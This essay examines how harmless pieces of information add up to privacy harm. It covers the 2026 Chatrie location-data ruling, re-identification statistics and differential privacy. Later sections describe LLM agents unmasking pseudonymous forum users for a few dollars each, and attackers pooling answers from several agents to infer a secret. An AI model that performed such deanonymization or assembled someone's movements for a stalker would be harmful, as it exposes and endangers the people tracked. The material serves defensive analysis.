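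Google could answer the warrant because more than 500 million people had turned on its Location History service. The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. The warrant had three steps. Google first gave the police data without names for the 19 users whose phones had been within 150 meters of the credit union during one hour. The police then picked nine of those users, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, both inside and outside the 150-meter radius. Finally, the police asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

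One location reading every two minutes gives about 60 readings in two hours. The phone records in *Carpenter* took about 14 hours to reach that number, and each located the phone much less precisely. Under a time limit, two hours of either kind of data would have counted as the same amount.

Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but let the evidence in because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, a panel of the Fourth Circuit held that there had been no search, since Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in two hours of data he had voluntarily shared with Google. The full court then upheld the result in one sentence, but its judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. They disagreed about more than the amount of data, but the tie shows how uncertain the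 law was for an officer in 2019.

### The ruling

On June 29, 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices decided that the police had searched Chatrie. Justice Kagan, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location records, and that police carry out a search when they get those records from a company, even if they take only two hours' worth. Justice Gorsuch agreed that there was a search but would have abandoned the *Katz* test. He considered the records Chatrie's property and so among his "effects", like the car in *Jones*.

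Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have decided the question. Barrett joined his arguments that neither older cases nor *Carpenter* protected these records, and wrote separately that she did not disagree with *Carpenter* itself.

The government had mainly argued that a couple of hours of location data reveals little. Kagan replied, quoting Sotomayor's opinion in *Jones*, that even one trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer. The police could also use Location History to start from a place, such as a gun show or a political rally, and see everyone who had been there.

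Kagan argued more broadly that Fourth Amendment protection has never started only when an intrusion "goes too far", a phrase from a 1922 case about when regulation takes so much of an owner's property rights that the government must pay for it. She wrote that searches work differently, since an officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz*, the agents recorded only 18 minutes of conversation.

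The comparison with a house is weak because a house has a door, so everyone can tell when an officer has looked inside, while a public road has no such boundary. Gorsuch asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should be a search if an officer could have tailed him for just as long without conducting one. Kagan answered partly that a phone also goes into homes and other private places. The government conceded that tracking someone into a home would "probably" be a search, even for two hours, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that an officer can't know in advance what the records will show, so whether something is a search can't depend on what it finds.

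### Choosing two hours from a whole life

Kagan's best answer to Gorsuch is that Location History, like the phone records in *Carpenter*, let the police look back in time. Unlike an officer tailing a car, they could decide afterward which hours they wanted. A year contains 4,380 two-hour blocks, many of which show the person asleep. Police limited to one block lose very little if they can choose it after learning when and where the crime happened. For this reason, the U.S. Supreme Court saw the short time window more as a convenience for the police than as a limit on their power.

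The Court rejected a limit based on amount, but it still considered the total. Under the mosaic theory, a judge adds up what the police collected. The majority in *Chatrie* instead looked at what the police could reach, which was nearly every movement of every user, and protected each part of it for that reason. This approach is close to what Gray and Citron had proposed, and it would also cover a department that looked up a hundred thousand residents for one evening each, since every lookup would be a search.

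### When the clock resets, and who shares it

In footnote 9, the U.S. Supreme Court added practical objections to what it called the government's "grace-period approach". Kagan asked whether a search would begin after two hours, six hours, one day or six days, and how often the clock would reset. With a six-hour limit, an officer might request records from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

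If the half-hour break resets the clock, an officer who keeps taking such breaks can get records of 92% of a person's movements. If it doesn't, the court has to say what would. A week-long break would reduce the problem but not remove it, since a patient officer could keep coming back for more records. If the clock never resets, an officer investigating a burglary this year might need a warrant for ten minutes of records because someone else used up the allowance in a fraud case ten years ago.

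The footnote also raised the question of what would happen if federal and state investigators were both working on the same crime, as they could have been in this case. With separate allowances, five agencies can together take five times as much as one, and splitting the requests among offices does not reduce the harm to the person being watched. With a shared allowance, an officer who asks for one hour may carry out a search without knowing it, because another agency took six hours the month before. The officer could avoid this only by checking a common record of every request, but some agencies would be reluctant to reveal whom they are investigating.

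A legislature could deal with most of this by choosing a rolling period and requiring agencies to keep such a record. The result would be arbitrary in places, but officers could follow it. A court deciding one case at a time would find that much harder, since it can't set up a register or revise its numbers every few years. Footnote 9 is therefore a stronger argument against judges inventing a limit than against having one. The majority also did not depend on the footnote, which supports an argument that already rested on the principle about intrusions that go "too far" and on the size of the database.

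### Alito's answer

Alito replied in a part of his dissent that no other justice joined. He agreed that a time limit raises line-drawing questions, but said that *Carpenter* had made them unavoidable when it distinguished a week or more of phone records from the bank records that older cases left unprotected. He argued that the majority's rule needs a line too, because someone has to say which kinds of records it covers. The police don't need a warrant for bank records, even though card payments can reveal visits to a psychiatrist or donations to a church, and few people can manage without a card. He asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and wondered which rule would govern location data from a service like Apple Pay.

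Alito is right that the U.S. Supreme Court replaced one line with another, but the new line is easier for an officer to use. The officer can tell whether a request for phone location records is a search from the kind of record alone, without knowing how much anyone took before, what other agencies are doing or what the police already know. A ruling on one kind of record also settles the matter for every later request of that kind, while a time limit would require a new count in each investigation. But nobody knows how courts will classify new kinds of records, and companies keep inventing them. Alito noted that a single company may sell phone service, process payments and run a shopping site, and may combine the data from all three.

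### Everything or nothing

The Court rejected the time limit, as Kerr wanted, but held that there was a search. Kerr had told the Court that there was no search, because Chatrie chose to turn on Location History and could have used a phone without it. He added that geofence warrants seemed to have solved few crimes, so they had not given the police the kind of new power that justified *Carpenter*.

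The objection to thresholds therefore can't settle which side should win. A court can eliminate a threshold by protecting every record or by protecting none, and the officer knows the rule in advance either way. To choose between them, the court has to weigh the burden of requiring warrants for many harmless lookups against the harm of allowing damaging ones without a warrant. Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* quotes Kerr calling the result "a surprising opinion", under which people may have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

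The government's argument about voluntary sharing would also have introduced a threshold. The government said people could live without Location History, since only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. At the hearing, it conceded that the case would be "much closer" if 80% had done so. The U.S. Supreme Court asked what percentage would be enough, and what would happen if a popular service later became less popular. The Court also noted that Google had repeatedly pressed users to turn the service on and had warned Android users that their devices might not "work correctly" without it.

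### The amount still matters for the warrant

Even if every record is protected, the police can usually get records with a proper warrant. The amount matters again at that stage. The U.S. Supreme Court said that judges checking whether a warrant is specific enough typically consider how large an area and how long a period it covers. Kerr had likewise argued that a geofence warrant should be narrow in both time and space. A magistrate still has to decide how much is too much, but only for one request and knowing what the police want the data for, so there doesn't need to be a number that works in every case.

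How well this works depends on the magistrate. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar writing for TeachPrivacy (2026), cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, over 93% of them on first submission, after a median review of three minutes. The approval rate may be high partly because officers apply only when they have good grounds. But three minutes is very little time to consider a warrant like the one in *Chatrie*. Justice Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, noted that the police had first asked for the wider data and account details of all 19 users. They narrowed the list only because Google insisted, as the warrant did not require them to.

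### What *Chatrie* leaves undecided

The Court sent the question of whether this warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit, although Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. Chatrie may still lose because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith, which is how Carpenter lost after his own victory at the Court. Since July 2025 Google has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. The ruling came seven years after the robbery and about a year after Google's change. That supports Kerr's warning about slow courts, but choosing a rule that avoids counting did not make the Court any faster.

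Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* lists other open questions. One is whether any geofence warrant can be valid, given that Google had to check every user's records to find the 19. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has held that such warrants are always unconstitutional. If the Supreme Court agreed, the police might also lose "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular antenna, and requests for everyone who searched for a certain phrase online. *Chatrie* also leaves open whether the government may buy location data from a broker, as a private company can.

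License-plate readers and pole cameras are harder to fit into an always-or-never rule. A plate reader photographs each passing car and records the time and place. An officer at the roadside could write down the same information in a notebook. But a network of readers can record weeks of someone's movements in a database that the police can search later. The reasoning about databases in *Chatrie* would favor protecting even one query. However, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Knotts* without overruling it, partly because the beeper in that case had followed a car only on public roads, where plate readers also record cars.

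The old problem is easy to see with a pole camera, which police may fix to a utility pole to film a house for months. Anyone walking past can see who is at the front door, and few judges would call one glance from an officer a search. But months of film show when the residents sleep, who visits and when the house is empty. If a court treats every fixed police camera as a search, the police might need a warrant for one that watches a busy intersection, and if it treats none as a search, they can film anyone's front door indefinitely. A judge who finds both results unacceptable has to decide how many days are too many.

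## Measuring what many harmless pieces reveal together

A judge deciding how many days of film are too many would welcome a calculated limit instead of an arbitrary one. The number of days only roughly indicates how much the records reveal, so the calculation would have to directly measure what they reveal. The easiest part to measure is how few records are enough to identify one person.

### How few places single someone out

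Suppose a phone company removes the names from its customers' location records and publishes the rest. Each customer is now a number with a list of places and times. Anyone who knows a few places where a customer named Ana was can search for lists that contain all of them. If only one list matches, it is Ana's, and it shows where else she went.

In 2013, de Montjoye and three colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and a time chosen at random from a person's record, were enough to single out 95% of them, according to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021). This is less surprising given how quickly each added point reduces the number of matches. If one person in 300 was near a given antenna in a given hour, then out of 20 million people about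 67,000 match one such point, 220 match two, and fewer than one matches three.

That calculation wrongly assumes that the points are unrelated. Neighbors who work in the same district share many of them. De Montjoye and his colleagues observed that the value of a new point depends heavily on the points already known, much as Kerr argued about police evidence. A record from the MIT campus at 3 a.m. rules out more people than one from downtown Boston on a Friday evening.

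Khaled El Emam thought these results came from datasets that were too small. He estimated that four points would single out only 1% of about 20 million people. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested his method on three months of records from a million people. From a sample of 200,000, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but they actually singled out about 70%. Three points singled out 93% and four singled out 98%.

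Their model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. This is an extrapolation. Assuming that people move independently of one another, they could prove only that the figure is at least 22%, or at least 87% with five points. The figure also varies between places. In the Chinese city of Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

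To name a person who is unique in the data, someone still has to get the data and learn a few of the person's whereabouts from elsewhere, which a colleague or a few dated holiday photos could supply. A limit meant to keep people anonymous would have to stop at one or two points, far below the hours and days that the courts discussed. Points beyond the fourth add almost nothing to identification, because the first four have already singled the person out.

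### Looking for a bend in the curve

In Antoine Jones's case, the police knew whose car they were tracking, and the question was how much a month of movements revealed about him. Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, in *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), proposed answering this question with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples and uses them to make predictions about new data.

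In their method, an analyst picks a question that the police should not be able to answer without a warrant, such as whether a couple has separated. The analyst trains a program on the movements of people whose answer is known, gives it longer and longer records of other people, and plots its accuracy against record length. Where the curve bends sharply upward, the police begin to learn more from each added day than from the day before, and the researchers say that a mosaic has formed. They would find a violation of privacy once the program is more likely than not to answer such a question correctly.

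In a 2012 study of phone data by Yaniv Altshuler and others, the accuracy of guesses about people rose unevenly as data accumulated. Accuracy at guessing a person's ethnicity hardly changed for five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after about 27 weeks. Accuracy at telling whether someone was born in America climbed at around 20 days, and accuracy at identifying someone's partner improved after five days.

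None of these bends falls at one week, the limit Bellovin and colleagues proposed. They based it on studies of routine. One estimated that people's whereabouts are up to 93% predictable, and another found that a person's current location is a good guide to where they will be exactly a week later. A week of tracking therefore covers most of a person's habits. Bellovin and colleagues called one week an upper bound for the average case, and Bellovin (2014), in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, called it a "tentative line" and "not firm". The seven days in *Carpenter*, four years later, don't confirm it, because that number matches the period covered by a court order.

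The authors never ran their experiment and were not sure that anyone could. The bend depends on the training data, the algorithm and the question, and police could ask any number of questions. Better software would also find patterns sooner, so the period of lawful tracking would shrink even if the law and what officers did stayed the same. The 93% figure concerns guessing where someone is, which is usually at home or at work, so it is little help in estimating how soon the police could discover a separation.

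A bend in the curve also shows where the police start learning faster, which may not be where they have learned too much. If accuracy rises steeply from the first day and then flattens, the curve has no upward bend, even though the police learn the most at the start. Bellovin and colleagues cite a study in which three days of GPS data were enough to tell, with 93% accuracy, whether a trip was to home, to work or for another purpose.

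The more-likely-than-not test has a different fault. Its result depends on how common the fact is. In the earlier example of the man outside the bar, two sightings raise the chance that he is a heavy drinker from 5% to 57%, which counts as a violation. If only one person in a thousand were a heavy drinker, four sightings would raise the chance from 0.1% to 38%. The police would have learned a great deal about him, but under the test there would be no violation until the fifth sighting.

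### Keeping a running total

Differential privacy limits how much a set of published answers can depend on any one person's data, and it keeps a running total of the privacy loss as the answers accumulate. It doesn't require the questions to be listed in advance.

Suppose a large employer tells anyone who asks how many of its staff have taken leave for depression. On Monday the answer is 420. Ana resigns on Tuesday, nobody else joins or leaves, and on Wednesday the answer is 419. Neither number identifies Ana by itself, but anyone who subtracts one from the other can tell that she took leave for depression. The employer can prevent this by adding random noise to each answer. If it publishes 413 on Monday and 427 on Wednesday, the subtraction reveals almost nothing about her, while both numbers still give a fair idea of how common such leave is.

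*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) covers the formal definition, which compares two databases that differ only in one person's data. For a number ε (epsilon), a way of answering questions is ε-differentially private if no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0, the answers don't depend on Ana's data at all. At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.105, so someone who thought it 50% likely that Ana had taken the leave could become at most 52.5% sure. At ε = 1, they could become at most 73% sure.

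A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. For a simple count, the typical error is about 1/ε, so with an ε of 0.1 the count is off by about ten. But if the employer adds fresh noise every time, someone can ask the same question a hundred times and average the answers. The errors mostly cancel, so the average is off by only about one, which is small enough to start revealing a single person's record. The employer therefore has to limit the total ε across all releases, which it can calculate using composition rules.

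Under basic composition, k releases with a privacy loss of at most ε each have a total loss of at most kε. This follows from the definition. Each release can multiply the odds by up to e^ε, so k releases can multiply them by up to e^(kε). A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total loss of at most 10. *Advanced Composition* (Smith, 2025) explains that nobody can prove a smaller total if the guarantee must hold without exception.

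To reach that total, however, every noisy answer would have to point the same way. In practice some will suggest that Ana took the leave and others that she didn't, and they partly cancel, like heads and tails. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove a rule called advanced composition, which allows a small probability d that the guarantee fails. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) gives the formula:

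total ε = ε × √(2k ln(1/d)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

The square-root part allows for an unlucky run in which most answers lean the same way, and the other part is the average leak. With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and d of one in a million, ln(1/d) is 13.8 and the square root is 52.6. Multiplying that by ε gives 5.26 for the unlucky run. The average leak adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.105, or 1.05, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 10.

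| Releases at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition, d = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

Both rules give valid upper limits, so the employer can use whichever is lower. Basic composition gives the lower limit up to about 34 releases. Advanced composition's limit is still somewhat higher than necessary. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) includes a comparison in which its totals were 30 to 40% above the best possible. A tighter formula from *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) lowers the example's total to about 5.8.

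Even a total of 6.3 is a weak guarantee. It allows the odds to change by a factor of about 550, enough to take someone from 50% to 99.8% sure. To keep the total for 100 releases down to 1, the employer would have to make each answer wrong by about 54 instead of ten. Someone has to judge whether the extra privacy justifies the larger error, because the calculation doesn't determine this. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) compares the total to a budget of money, which a system's designer has to set and then divide among the system's parts. Once the designer has set the limit, the total can be added up exactly.

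This budget also avoids two problems that the Supreme Court raised in *Chatrie* about a time limit: whether agencies share one allowance, and when the clock resets. The employer counts every answer against the same budget, whoever asked, so five agencies can't get five allowances. The budget doesn't reset, because an old answer is as useful for subtraction as a new one. But it eventually runs out, and then the employer has to stop answering, even if the next question is the most important one.

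### Why an agent can't just keep a privacy budget

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes differential privacy as a way to measure the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. An agent that searches the web has no such dataset. Nobody can determine what the web would look like without Ana's data, because facts about her are scattered through other people's posts, club newsletters and court records, and the pages keep changing.

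An agent's answers also need to be exact. If a user asks which school a teacher works at, the agent can't usefully reply with a random school nearby. An exact answer about one person has no finite ε, because the agent would always give that answer if it were true and never if it were false. A single lookup would therefore exhaust any budget, and an agent that followed the rule strictly couldn't answer any question of this kind.

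The recipient's prior knowledge causes a less obvious problem. The limit on how far an answer can shift the odds holds whatever the recipient already knew, so the employer in the example, unlike Kerr's judge, never has to find out what that was. But the limit applies only to the shift, not to where the odds end up. A man looking for his former wife may already know her town, new surname and car, and need only the street. The agent sees an ordinary question about an address, and a running total of its own answers wouldn't include what he learned elsewhere.

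Differential privacy also permits some inferences by design. If a study finds that people with a certain weekly routine are usually about to separate, anyone who sees Ana's routine can apply the finding to her, even if she was never in the study. Bellovin and colleagues worried about this kind of inference.

### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Even without a formula, researchers can measure what harmless pieces reveal together by combining them. People who post under a made-up name often reveal their job in one comment and their city in another, and until recently it took a skilled person hours to put such remarks together. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do it cheaply.

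The researchers needed cases where they could check the answer without exposing anyone, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, and an agent with web search then tried to work out who each person was. It identified 226 correctly (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per account. The researchers also tried 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some details. They judged that the agent had identified nine of the scientists, but had no answer key to check this against.

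In a larger test without web search, models looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The models summarized each person's posts, picked out similar candidates, and either chose one or declined to guess. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

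Their experiment on film discussions comes closest to measuring H(n), because it counts the pieces. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users and separated what each had written in the main film forum from what they had written in smaller ones, as if two people had written them. The models saw only opinions about films and had to match the halves. These are the results with the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct:

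| Films discussed in both halves | Users | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

No single opinion about a film is sensitive, and one shared film was rarely enough to identify someone, but ten or more were enough about half the time. The identification rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of films, so the harm looks more like it grows with the number of films than with the number of pairs. People who post about many films may also be easier to match for other reasons, such as writing more about each film, so the number of films may not explain the whole increase.

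Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may succeed less often on the internet at large than in their tests. People who link their own accounts were probably never very careful about anonymity, and two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart. The researchers expect wrong guesses to be no more common elsewhere. But even if 90% of matches are correct, anyone who used such a system to unmask a thousand critics would wrongly accuse about a hundred people.

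The researchers suggest limiting how fast outsiders can download posts, detecting automated collection, and having the companies that run the models monitor their use. They tested none of these measures. They are pessimistic about getting models to refuse, because the work breaks down into summarizing, searching and ranking, which millions of people ask for every day. They think the models find only what a good investigator could, but make the investigation cheap, and that its cost had protected most people.

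### Secrets divided among several agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested defenses in a setting where several agents each hold part of the information. In one of their examples, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has a record of what each customer number bought, and another handles insurance claims. From their answers, someone can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart. No agent has this information by itself, and each gives an answer it is allowed to give.

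The researchers invented 119 scenarios of this kind, with both harmful and legitimate conclusions to draw from the combined answers. They gave the model playing the attacker a correct plan of what to find out, so the results don't depend on its ability to devise one. The table shows how three models from 2025 performed as the defending agents, giving the percentage of harmful attempts that failed and then the percentage of legitimate tasks that succeeded.

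| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step only | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Also knowing the sensitive combinations and past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| Also estimating what the asker knows and wants | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| One agent voting several times, any vote can block | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
| Agents pooling their histories, any agent can block | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

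In the top row, the Qwen agents stopped 31% of harmful attempts, but 31% of legitimate tasks also failed, and the two Gemini figures match as well. These agents therefore gave no sign of telling harmful attempts from legitimate tasks, and the attacker may have failed only as often as anyone else who had to combine several answers. Telling the agents which combinations were sensitive and letting them see past questions made a large difference only for GPT-5. A record of earlier questions evidently doesn't help much unless the model can work out what the questioner is trying to learn.

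When someone goes from one agent to the next, the benefit of pooling the agents' histories depends on the model. With Qwen and Gemini, pooling raised the success rate on legitimate tasks, from 57% to 70% for Qwen and from 61% to 70% for Gemini, but a single agent voting several times blocked more harmful attempts than the pooled group did. An agent that can't see the other conversations can still protect the secret by being suspicious of everyone, though it then turns away more people with good reasons for asking. With GPT-5, pooling mainly improved the blocking.

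The best combination of model and defense, Gemini with pooled histories, handled both the harmful and the legitimate version of a scenario correctly only 62% of the time. Every defense below the top row relied on a list of sensitive combinations, which the researchers could supply because they had invented the secrets. A company could write such a list for its own customer tables, but nobody could write one for everything on the web. The attacker was a fairly small model following a fixed plan, and a more capable one might have rephrased its questions when an agent refused.

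Patil and colleagues put all the agents in one system, where the agents could share what people had asked. If someone gets the names from one company's agent and the purchases from another's, neither agent sees the other conversation. The companies could pool their records of what everyone had asked to catch this, but the combined records could reveal more about the users than any one company knew.

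## Which legal ways of adding up small acts fit AI agents

An agent can't use a formula to work out how many harmless answers are too many, so someone has to write a rule. The courts' reasoning about location tracking is an obvious starting point, because judges had to decide openly whether to count small acts together. An example helps test whether that reasoning suits agents.

### Thirty questions about one woman

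Every evening for thirty days, a man asks an agent where a woman named Nora Lind was that day. The agent searches the public web. On the first evening, it finds her in a photo from a trade fair. On the second, it finds her time among the members' results posted by a running club. Some evenings it finds nothing.

Under the sequential approach, the agent judges each request by itself. The page is public, and anyone could have found it in ten minutes. The trade fair is over, so knowing that Nora was there hardly helps anyone find her. The agent approves this answer and the other 29, because each request looks like the first.

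Taken together, the same answers form a timetable. Thirty days include every weekday at least four times, so if Nora ran with the club on all four Tuesdays, the man knows where to wait for her on the fifth. The series of questions is also evidence about why he is asking. Someone who asks once may want to know whether a colleague reached the conference, but few people need to know where the same woman was on thirty consecutive days. An assistant filling in her expenses might.

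Judging the whole sequence gives the better verdict on day thirty, but by then the verdict is least useful. The agent has to decide on day one, without knowing whether the man will come back. On day eight it can compare two Tuesdays for the first time, so it could reasonably stop then and ask what the list is for.

An example with invented numbers shows the drawback of waiting. Suppose 10,000 people ask an agent where someone was on a particular day, and 40 of them are still asking about the same person on the eighth day. Ten of those 40 are the only stalkers in the whole group. Refusing everyone on the first day stops the ten stalkers but turns away 9,990 harmless people. Waiting until the eighth day turns away only 30 harmless people, but by then each stalker has had seven answers.

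Waiting looks far better, unless a single answer can do the damage, as when Nora's violent former husband asks where she is tonight. For requests like his, the agent needs a rule about single answers, which no method of adding up can replace.

### What carries over from the location cases

The cost argument, which the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Chatrie*, also applies to Nora. A private investigator who spent two hours a day on her at $80 an hour would have charged $4,800 for the month, while an ordinary subscription covers thirty questions to an agent.

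Before anyone gets hurt, an evaluator can look for this kind of change by asking what used to limit an act and whether agents remove that limit. But cost also kept people from doing useful things, such as claiming €50 they were owed. A fall in cost is a reason to investigate, but the evaluator still has to show harm.

The power to search backward also carries over to AI agents. Justice Kagan pointed out that it covers places as well as people, so a protest march or a private home has in effect been under surveillance all along. An agent can likewise search years of people's posts, and it is too late for Nora to be more careful about what she posted in 2016.

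Instead of asking on thirty evenings, the man can ask for the whole month on the last one and get the same timetable. An evaluator who counts requests would count thirty in the first case and one in the second, so it is better to count the days revealed.

The argument about patterns also fits AI agents, and it applies to more than facts about people. Government lawyers argued in *Chatrie* that one stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why someone went there. That is often true, and it is a good reason to look at thirty stops together. Similarly, an operator who sends a city councillor four hundred emails under different names is trying to fake public opinion, but any one of those emails read alone would look like one person's opinion.

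### Where the comparison breaks down

The courts were answering the yes-or-no question of whether the police had carried out a search. The U.S. Supreme Court, quoting a 1948 case, wrote that a search is "good or bad when it starts". That rule suits an officer, who has to know beforehand whether to get a warrant, but it doesn't work as a measure of harm. An evaluator who followed it would give recording two hours of someone's movements the same score as recording ten years of them.

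An agent can adjust its response to the degree of harm. It can answer in full, name the city but not the street, ask what the information is for, or refuse. This weakens Kerr's objection to thresholds. Four possible responses require three thresholds instead of one, but a mistake at any of them does less damage, because a person just past the first threshold is denied only the street name.

Judges also review a single investigation after the fact, with months to think and lawyers arguing both sides, while an agent hears one side and has a few seconds to decide. The people who write the agent's rules must cover millions of conversations they will never read, and they will get some cases wrong that a judge would have decided correctly.

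However, companies that run agents can experiment with limits, like the legislatures that Kerr preferred to courts. For example, a company can set a seven-day limit in March, see in April whom it caught, and raise it to ten days.

A more basic difference is that the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, and the man asking about Nora is a private person who can't arrest her. He may be dangerous in other ways, but most people who use an agent want something legitimate, and some, such as a reporter following a mayor's travels, do work the public needs.

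The police can also obtain location records despite the rule by applying to a magistrate for a warrant, and in an emergency they may be able to skip even that, as Kagan noted. A user whose agent refuses has nobody to apply to, so an agent that treated every location request as the Court treats a police request would restrict private people more than the Constitution restricts the police. To copy the courts fairly, a company would need something like the warrant as well, perhaps a review by an employee, which would be expensive for a product with millions of users.

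Finally, companies may be able to add up small acts in cases where courts can't. The judge Kerr describes doesn't know what the police knew beforehand, and an officer can't see what another agency took last month. But a company that hosts an agent may have a timestamped record of every question a user asked and every reply.

These logs also create a privacy risk for Nora, since they record her movements as well as the man's questions. A company that keeps them for a year to protect her is keeping a record she would not want anyone to have. It could reduce the risk by storing only a count and a scrambled form of her name. Either way, the count will miss questions the man asks from a new account or through another company's agent.

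The location cases therefore give an evaluator good reasons to be suspicious, but they don't provide a good rule for acting on that suspicion. The evaluator can borrow their questions about cost, searching backward and patterns. For the rule, it makes sense to look at areas of law where someone has already settled what to count, over what period and with what result.

### A crawler that others would copy

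In the late 1990s, Bidder's Edge ran a website that let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. Its crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, made about 100,000 requests a day to eBay to copy listings. eBay allowed this for a while, then objected and blocked 169 internet addresses. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its requests through other computers.

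In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), Judge Whyte of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide whether to stop Bidder's Edge's crawler before the trial. By eBay's figures, the crawler caused 1.11% to 1.53% of the load on the listing servers, and eBay couldn't point to any disruption. eBay compared the requests to an army of 100,000 robots checking prices in a competitor's store. Whyte replied that the robots would be fewer than two in every hundred customers, and that the other customers wouldn't see them.

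Whyte stopped the crawler anyway, mainly because he expected others to follow. If, for example, each new crawler added 1.5% to the load and eBay had 20% to spare, eBay could handle thirteen of them, but a fourteenth would overload it. He had some evidence for his prediction, since Bidder's Edge admitted that it kept crawling because rival sites were listing eBay's auctions. He also reasoned that even if eBay had allowed individual queries, Bidder's Edge exceeded that permission by repeating them automatically.

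eBay had wanted Bidder's Edge to search its site only when a shopper asked for something, which would have reduced the load. Many agents work this way today, fetching a page because a user has just asked a question. Whether this is lighter than crawling depends on how many people ask.

The Supreme Court of California limited this reasoning in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails over 21 months criticizing how the company treated its staff. Each went to thousands of employees, perhaps as many as 35,000, and he took people off his list if they asked. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property), the same claim on which eBay had won its order.

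The California court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three, because his emails hadn't damaged or slowed Intel's computers and nothing suggested that other people would do the same. The majority read the eBay decision as depending on whether others were likely to imitate the defendant. It contrasted that decision with *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, where a judge had found no trespass and no sign of "dozens or more parasites joining the fray".

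In California, a company whose argument relies on what others might do has to show that they are likely to do it. This is a sensible requirement because the argument could otherwise be used to forbid almost anything, since nearly every act would be harmful if enough people copied it.

The ruling also shows how much the outcome depends on which harm a law counts. If each of the six mailings had reached 35,000 people and taken a minute to read, together they would have used 3,500 hours of working time. The Supreme Court of California held that lost working time is not an injury to a computer, though it left room for other kinds of lawsuit. A claim for injury to a computer would not cover most of curl's problem, because the bug reports exhaust the maintainers but don't harm the servers.

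The imitation that Whyte predicted has since happened on a large scale. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used for downloading its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI models. Bots overall made about 35% of its page views but 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve, because they fetch pages that few human readers open.

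The site's owner could probably meet California's test if one company caused a burden of that size. If fifty companies each cause a little over 1%, each can make the argument that Bidder's Edge made, but a judge would no longer have to predict whether others will join in.

### A fixed sum and a ban on dodging it

A US bank must file a report with the government when one person's cash deposits or withdrawals total more than $10,000 in a business day. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it must count them together as $11,000. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, also requires the bank to count all its domestic branches as one institution.

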